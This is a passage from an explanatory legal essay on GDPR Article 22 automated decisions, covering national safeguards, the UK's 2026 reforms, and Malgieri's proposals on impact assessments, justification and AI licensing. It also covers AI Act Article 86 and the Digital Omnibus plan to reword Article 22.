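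Favourable decisions therefore seem to fall under Article 22, but a national law may need to do very little to make them acceptable. De Bellis notes that the Charter guarantees a hearing only before an administrative measure that would affect someone adversely. A policyholder whose insurer has paid her whole claim has nothing to contest. But it can be hard to decide what counts as favourable. Someone who asks for a quote and gets one has had her request granted, but if the price is twice her neighbour's, she might well want to know why. Germany's wording mostly avoids this problem because it concerns claims, not prices. The Irish wording is less specific, and a court should read it narrowly.

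### Which safeguards protect people best

Malgieri singled out three national approaches as innovative: the explanations in France and Hungary, the review procedures in Ireland and the UK, and Slovenia's impact assessment. An explanation helps people who suspect a mistake in their own case. A notice with a deadline helps people who would not otherwise know they could object. An impact assessment helps people who will never complain, if the controller does it honestly.

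If a legislature could adopt only one model, the French one would have the strongest claim, because the other two partly depend on it. A reviewer who cannot find out how the system weighted the facts is likely to confirm its result, and a controller that cannot explain its system will struggle to assess the risks. The French model's main weakness is that people have to ask for an explanation. Adding the British notice would have helped, since it told people about their options when they needed them.

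### Fragmentation

Castets-Renard argued more broadly that the GDPR gave member states too much flexibility, leaving the EU with rules too weak and varied to protect people and without the single digital market it wanted. McCullagh and colleagues also questioned whether the varied national adaptations were compatible with the GDPR. Hofmann (2023) viewed the variety in public law more favourably, treating national approaches as experiments from which other countries can learn.

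The market argument against differing national rules is weaker here than in most of data protection law, because the most detailed national safeguards bind public authorities, which do not compete across borders. Germany's insurance rule is more of a problem for business, since an insurer operating in several countries may have to handle the same claim differently in each. Unequal protection is the more serious objection. Two people refused the same kind of benefit by similar software may get very different answers because one lives in France and the other in Spain.

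The Court of Justice has since narrowed that gap. Castets-Renard assumed that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of an individual decision, so what each state added mattered a great deal. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, everyone subject to an Article 22 decision has that right, and national law mainly determines how detailed the explanation must be. Hofmann's argument also has some historical support, because Article 22 itself began as a French experiment.

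### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The UK has left the EU and no longer has Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), controllers may now take significant automated decisions as long as they provide safeguards, except where the decisions involve special category data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

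This reverses the default, since an EU controller needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2), while a British one usually needs only an ordinary legal ground for processing the data. But the safeguards cover more decisions than the old section 14, which applied only to decisions that a law required or authorised. Article 22C requires controllers to tell people about significant automated decisions and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22A also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so under the statute a token click by a human is not enough.

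A British applicant refused credit by software therefore keeps most of the rights she would have in the EU after the decision is made, but she can no longer argue that the lender should not have automated it at all. This loss matters most to people who would struggle to use a complaints procedure, and it makes the quality of the human review more important than before.

### Whether anyone applies the national rules

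Article 22 has seen more use than *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an article written in 2019, predicted. The article expected little use because the provision's predecessor in the 1995 Directive had been a "dead letter". By May 2022, Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* drew on more than 70 cases from 18 European Economic Area countries, the UK and the EU's own data protection supervisor. These were 19 court rulings and more than 50 decisions, opinions and guidelines from regulators, on subjects from the grading of students to tax fraud.

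In these cases, authorities were mostly enforcing the GDPR itself. In many of them, the automated system did not meet the conditions of Article 22, and the regulator relied on general duties such as fairness and transparency. Sweden, which Malgieri placed in the "negative" group, is an example. In March 2022 its regulator fined Klarna, a payments company, partly because the company's privacy notice listed the types of data it used for credit decisions but not what would lead to a refusal. The regulator did not need a special national safeguard to reach this decision. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, sees the decision as an early version of the standard that the Court of Justice adopted in 2025.

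Courts have also created safeguards where legislatures had not. Italy was in the "negative" group too, but its highest administrative court, the Council of State, has used Article 22 to require human involvement in automated administrative decisions that significantly affect people. Dutch courts have held that the ordinary obligation to give reasons includes a duty to disclose the data and assumptions behind such decisions. In De Bellis's hypothetical tax case, courts in Italy, the Netherlands and Spain would strike down an unexplained penalty because the authority had given no reasons. In Germany, the taxpayer could have the demand for extra tax annulled for lack of evidence. A country's general administrative law may therefore protect people more than its data protection act does.

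Courts, however, protect people unevenly. Mike reports a study of European case law by Metikoš and Ausloos, who found that national courts disagreed about whether Article 15(1)(h) applies only to Article 22 decisions or more widely. But the courts consistently wanted explanations to address the particular decision and help the person contest it. Rossi criticises 2025 rulings by courts in Bremen and Austria for reading Article 22 too narrowly when software had made only part of a decision.

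The best-known test of France's distinctive safeguard involved university admissions, and the result was mixed. French universities may use algorithms to help rank applicants from the national platform Parcoursup. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) recounts how the students' union UNEF sought publication of the universities' criteria and the dispute reached the Constitutional Council. Parliament had partly exempted universities from the usual duties about algorithms to keep the admissions panels' deliberations secret. In April 2020 the Council accepted the exemption but required each university to publish its criteria after the admissions round and say how far it had used an algorithm. This helped future applicants, but the information came too late for rejected students to influence that year's round.

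## Malgieri's later work on impact assessments and justification, and the plan to change Article 22

An explanation can help an applicant find a mistake in her own case, but not a pattern of refusals across an ethnic group. From 2020, Malgieri worked increasingly on duties that concern the whole decision-making system, often with Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado. The two thought the debate about a right to explanation had become too narrow. They wanted lawyers to look at Article 35 of the GDPR as well, which requires a controller to carry out an impact assessment before it begins high-risk processing.

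### Three layers of explanation

Article 35 requires an impact assessment for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly significant decisions, so most controllers that rely on an exception in Article 22 need one. The controller must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and plan measures against them. If a high risk would remain despite those measures, the controller must consult the regulator before processing starts.

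Kaminski and Malgieri's *Multi-layered explanations from algorithmic impact assessments in the GDPR* (2020) uses impact assessments as a source for three kinds of explanation: general information about the algorithm, explanations about groups, and a legal justification of individual decisions. A credit bureau's description of its processing would provide the general information, such as which data the bureau uses and how it combines them. Its tests for bias might show that people in certain districts fail far more often than others, which is an explanation about a group. For an individual decision, the bureau would tell the applicant how it applied its method to her and why the law allowed it to.

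The GDPR already determines who receives two of these. Everyone whose data the bureau collects should get the general information under Articles 13 and 14, and an applicant can ask about her own case under Article 15. But residents of a badly scored district have no right, as a group, to learn how the system treats them. They would have to file many separate requests and compare the answers.

The group layer therefore depends on publication, which the GDPR doesn't require. In a passage of their article quoted on Altmetric, Kaminski and Malgieri note that regulators recommend publication only as a best practice, and they call the assessment "a form of monitored self-regulation". If the bureau doesn't publish its assessment, the work may still help it answer individual requests, and a regulator can demand to see the document. But journalists and consumer groups can't check whether the bureau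 looked for bias. Kaminski and Malgieri therefore proposed that controllers disclose meaningful information from their assessments, though not necessarily the whole document.

They also argued that an impact assessment is itself one of the "suitable safeguards" in Article 22. If a court agreed, a controller that skipped the assessment would breach Article 22 as well as Article 35. Article 22 doesn't mention impact assessments, but its list of safeguards is only a minimum, so an assessment could still qualify as one.

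Kaminski and Malgieri described the process as circular. If twenty applicants successfully contest refusals caused by the same outdated address register, the bureau has found a fault in its system that belongs in the next version of the assessment. The GDPR partly supports this, since it requires a review when the risks change.

### Why an accurate explanation may not be enough

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan and tells her that she would have got it if she had bought less baby food. The bank got her purchase records from a supermarket loyalty scheme, and its model rated her a higher risk because customers like her had fallen behind on repayments more often. The explanation is true, short and easy to understand, so it might well meet the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The decision may still be unlawful, because the supermarket collected the data for another purpose and the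 bank's rule may discriminate against women.

In *"Just" Algorithms* (2021), Malgieri argued that the controller should have to prove that its system is not unfair, discriminatory, obscure or otherwise unlawful. He called this proof a justification and thought the controller could derive it from the impact assessment. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, distinguished justification from explanation more fully. A justification requires an outside standard and proof that the decision meets it, whereas an explanation describes how the system reached its result.

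Malgieri and Pasquale took their standard from the data protection principles in Article 5 of the GDPR. Under these principles, the bank would have to show that an exception in Article 22 applies and that it may reuse data from a loyalty scheme. It would have to show that it needs to know about groceries to assess a loan, that the purchase records are correct and recent, and that the model predicts repayment well. It would also have to keep the data secure and give the applicant a working way to contest the refusal. The bank would have to show that the decision is fair, which for them includes respecting people's expectations, avoiding discrimination and manipulation, and not exploiting the bank's greater power.

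The applicant still needs the explanation, because without it she would never find out about the baby food. Malgieri and Pasquale therefore made transparency part of the justification. But they also suggested that explaining a particular result may be "nearly impossible" with some deep-learning systems, and that the controller should then rely on other forms of accountability. According to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, legal debates overlook how hard it is to explain a model's output. Since the Court's ruling, a controller making Article 22 decisions can't give a justification instead of an explanation, but it can be asked for both.

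The legal basis for requiring a justification is Article 5(2), which requires controllers to be able to show that they comply with the GDPR's principles. A commentary published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly concludes from it that a controller must show that the correlations in its algorithm are meaningful and unbiased. Malgieri and Pasquale go further and treat algorithmic decisions as "illegal by default" until the controller justifies them. The Court of Justice partly moved in this direction in a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, when it held that the controller must prove that its security was adequate. But that case concerned a claim for damages, and it doesn't follow that a regulator may fine a company without establishing a breach. Article 5(2) also doesn't oblige the bank to send the woman its proof. The justification statement, like the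 "legibility test" of 2017, is a sensible way to meet existing duties but isn't itself a duty.

### Vague standards and self-assessment

Malgieri and Pasquale concede that neither the GDPR nor the guidelines and case law define fairness well, so a company could object that it can't prove its system fair. They respond by breaking fairness down into narrower questions, like the ones about the bank. This works for some questions, such as whether the bank needs grocery data, which a regulator can investigate. It works less well when the principles conflict. Malgieri and Pasquale admit that an accurate system can still perpetuate injustice, and they ask controllers to read the principles together, which leaves open how much accuracy a bank should give up to treat two groups more equally.

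Proof can also be hard to obtain lawfully. The bank may need to know its applicants' ethnicity to show that it doesn't disadvantage an ethnic group, but the GDPR restricts the use of such data. In 2025, the European Commission proposed making it easier to use this data to find and correct bias in any AI system. According to Leiden University's *The Digital Omnibus is a risk for our digital rights* (2025), Malgieri thought this could help reduce discrimination but would normalise very intrusive processing unless it came with strict conditions, such as rapid deletion and a ban on passing the data on.

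Self-assessment is the more serious problem. The bank would write its own justification, based on its own tests, and has a strong incentive to find that it passes. Malgieri and Pasquale cite research in which justifications changed users' attitudes to a system more than other kinds of explanation did. They present this as an advantage, but it should also worry them, because a company can use a persuasive justification to defend a bad system. Someone independent has to check the justification, and they proposed involving a public authority before anyone uses the system.

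### Licensing AI before use

Under Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal, a high-risk system would be unlawful until its provider got a licence. The provider would have to show that the system was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate for its purpose and correctable. Authorities could require audits and renewals later, because a company might meet the standards once and then abandon them. The provider would also publish its justification, or at least a summary, so that people could use it to contest decisions.

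They gave two main reasons for acting in advance. Fines come late, and a large company can treat them as a cost of doing business. Banning a product that people already depend on can also do harm. When Italy's regulator acted against the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, some users were distressed at losing it. A licence avoids this harm because nobody relies on the system yet.

A licence could also allow one use of a technology and forbid another. Researchers found that people who searched Bing for information about Parkinson's disease had distinctive tremors in their mouse movements, which only machine learning could detect. Malgieri and Pasquale would license a healthcare provider to use this for early diagnosis, but not a company that wanted to discriminate against people who might be ill. Even a perfectly accurate explanation would come too late for someone an insurer had already rejected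 on this basis.

The obvious objection to a licensing system is its cost, and Malgieri and Pasquale accept that it may seem unworkable when companies of every size use AI. They would begin with the largest companies' most troubling practices, perhaps systems that affect more than a million people, and fund the regulator through licence fees. They also recognise that a start-up that scores students can do great harm, so they want lighter duties for small companies instead of exemptions. This compromise is fair in principle, but the authority would still have to decide which small systems are dangerous, and it can't know that without examining them.

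Under the 1995 Directive, Italy required its regulator's authorisation for the use of sensitive data, and France required authorisation for several kinds of high-risk processing. Malgieri and Pasquale use these examples to show that prior approval is feasible. But the GDPR's legislators abolished the Directive's related duty to notify regulators of processing because, according to recital 89, it created burdens without always improving protection. A licensing authority would have to examine applications properly to avoid the same result, and the article does not estimate the staff or money it would need.

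Malgieri and Pasquale regarded the draft AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, as a "timid" version of their proposal. It required a "conformity assessment" of high-risk systems before sale, but they objected that it covered too few systems, didn't refer to fairness and kept the documents confidential. The act is less like a licensing scheme than their comparison suggests. Under the final version of 2024, the provider of most high-risk systems outside biometrics, including credit scoring, checks its own compliance and no authority approves the system first, so the act doesn't solve the problem of self-assessment either.

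### Giving affected people a say

Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, looked to the people affected by controllers' systems as another check on controllers. Article 35(9) of the GDPR already requires a controller to seek the views of those people or their representatives during an impact assessment. But the duty applies only "where appropriate", and the regulators' guidelines suggest that a survey may be enough. The AI Act requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, but only encourages them to consult the groups it may affect.

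Kaminski and Malgieri drew on American cities that had given residents a role in controlling police surveillance. In Seattle, a working group of seven advises the city on surveillance technology, and at least five of them must represent organisations that protect heavily surveilled communities. Such boards have a mixed record. Most can only give advice, and a national study that Kaminski and Malgieri cite questioned whether many of them were useful.

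This is why Kaminski and Malgieri want the law to give participation "teeth". A legislature could let affected groups veto a system. If a veto went too far, it could instead require a company to explain why it consulted nobody, as draft Californian rules of November 2024 did, or to report every objection it overrode. Enough objections could trigger an investigation. They also want to let groups contest a system collectively. That would have suited the Uber drivers, who shared a complaint about the same software and needed an association to pursue it.

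Kaminski and Malgieri acknowledge that compulsory consultation could overwhelm small companies, exhaust volunteers and give influence to the best-funded groups. They suggest concentrating on riskier systems and paying participants from public budgets, fines on large technology companies or a special tax. Funding is probably the most important proposal, because a tenants' association can't assess a credit model without technical help. The veto is harder to defend, because people who lose from a system may have good reasons to block it or may merely be losing an unfair advantage. Kaminski and Malgieri leave the methods for resolving such conflicts to other researchers.

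### A separate right to explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the final AI Act also contains a right to explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about someone on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

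The high-risk systems include those used for credit scoring, recruitment, managing workers and deciding on public benefits. Article 86 excludes systems used as safety components of critical infrastructure, and other laws may restrict the right it grants. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. It can therefore apply where Article 22 may not, such as when a loan officer seriously weighs a score against an applicant's payslips.

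In other respects the GDPR is broader. It covers automated decisions in any sector, including those made by simple software that follows human-written rules, which the AI Act doesn't treat as AI. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so someone with a claim under Article 15 of the GDPR would normally use that. The two could still complement each other in a case like CK's, where Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the score under the GDPR and the phone operator could have to explain under Article 86 what part the score played in its refusal. Neither provision requires the companies to justify the decision in Malgieri's sense.

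Article 86 of the AI Act applies from 2 August 2026, the act's general application date. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the main requirements for high-risk systems, which are in Chapter III. The proposal did not change the date for Article 86, which is in a later chapter, but the rule that defines which systems are high-risk is also in Chapter III. If that rule is postponed, a bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet, so nobody can use Article 86 against it. Leiden University reports that Malgieri criticised the delay because people could remain without the full protections in areas such as welfare, credit and education.

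### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The postponement was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the Commission presented in November 2025. Another part would reword Article 22 of the GDPR. The current text begins with a person's right "not to be subject to" a solely automated decision and then lists exceptions. The new text would begin by stating that a controller may take such a decision only on the three existing grounds of contract, law or explicit consent.

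EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes this as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Logically, the shift is small, because a controller that may automate decisions "only" in three situations may not do so in any others, whether or not anyone objects. The new wording would make it harder to argue, as Thouvenin and colleagues did, that Article 22 is only a right that people must invoke. It might still affect doubtful cases, because courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and the new text would no longer present the three grounds as exceptions.

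The change to the contract ground matters more. Currently, a controller may automate a decision if this is "necessary" for a contract. Under the regulators' guidelines, it isn't necessary if the controller could use another effective method that intrudes less on privacy. An online lender that could afford loan officers therefore risks breaching Article 22 if it leaves refusals to software. The proposal would make the contract ground available even if a human could take the decision. If several automated methods were equally effective, the lender would have to choose the least intrusive, but it wouldn't have to compare them with human review.

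The Commission's stated reason was legal certainty. That argument has some force, since the GDPR doesn't define "necessary", and a human could make almost any decision if cost didn't matter. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's overview, accordingly describes the change as a refinement. But the Commission could have clarified the word without favouring controllers so strongly. EDRi (2026) argued in a separate paper on the package that the new test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

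Malgieri made a similar criticism in interviews with EUobserver and Al Jazeera. As Leiden University summarises it, he expected organisations to leave more decisions about loans, insurance, jobs and schooling to software. He also thought people would find it harder to get a proper human review, learn the reasons for a decision or challenge it. The first prediction is convincing, because the proposal would remove a legal obstacle to replacing human reviewers. The point about explanation and contestation needs qualifying, because the proposal keeps the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, and an applicant refused by software can demand an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) that she might not get from a loan officer. But she would lose the argument that a human should have decided in the first place, as British applicants did in February 2026.

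Another amendment could make those rights harder to use by letting controllers refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A platform might cite it to refuse a driver who plans to sue for lost earnings and wants to know why he was blocked. A court should reject that argument, since the Court of Justice has held that the explanation exists partly to help people contest decisions, but the driver might have to go to court to get the explanation.

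The package would also change the impact assessments on which much of Malgieri's later work depends. EU-wide lists would determine which processing needs an assessment, and a common template would set out how to do it. Malgieri accepted that this could harmonise practice, but he feared that assessments would become tick-box exercises and that the lists would soon fall behind new uses of data. He and Kaminski had themselves called for a model assessment, so he isn't against templates as such. A template would be most useful if it made controllers record the effects on groups and the objections that they would prefer to leave out.

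Article 22 can change only if the Council and Parliament agree on a single text. Until then, controllers have to comply with the current article.
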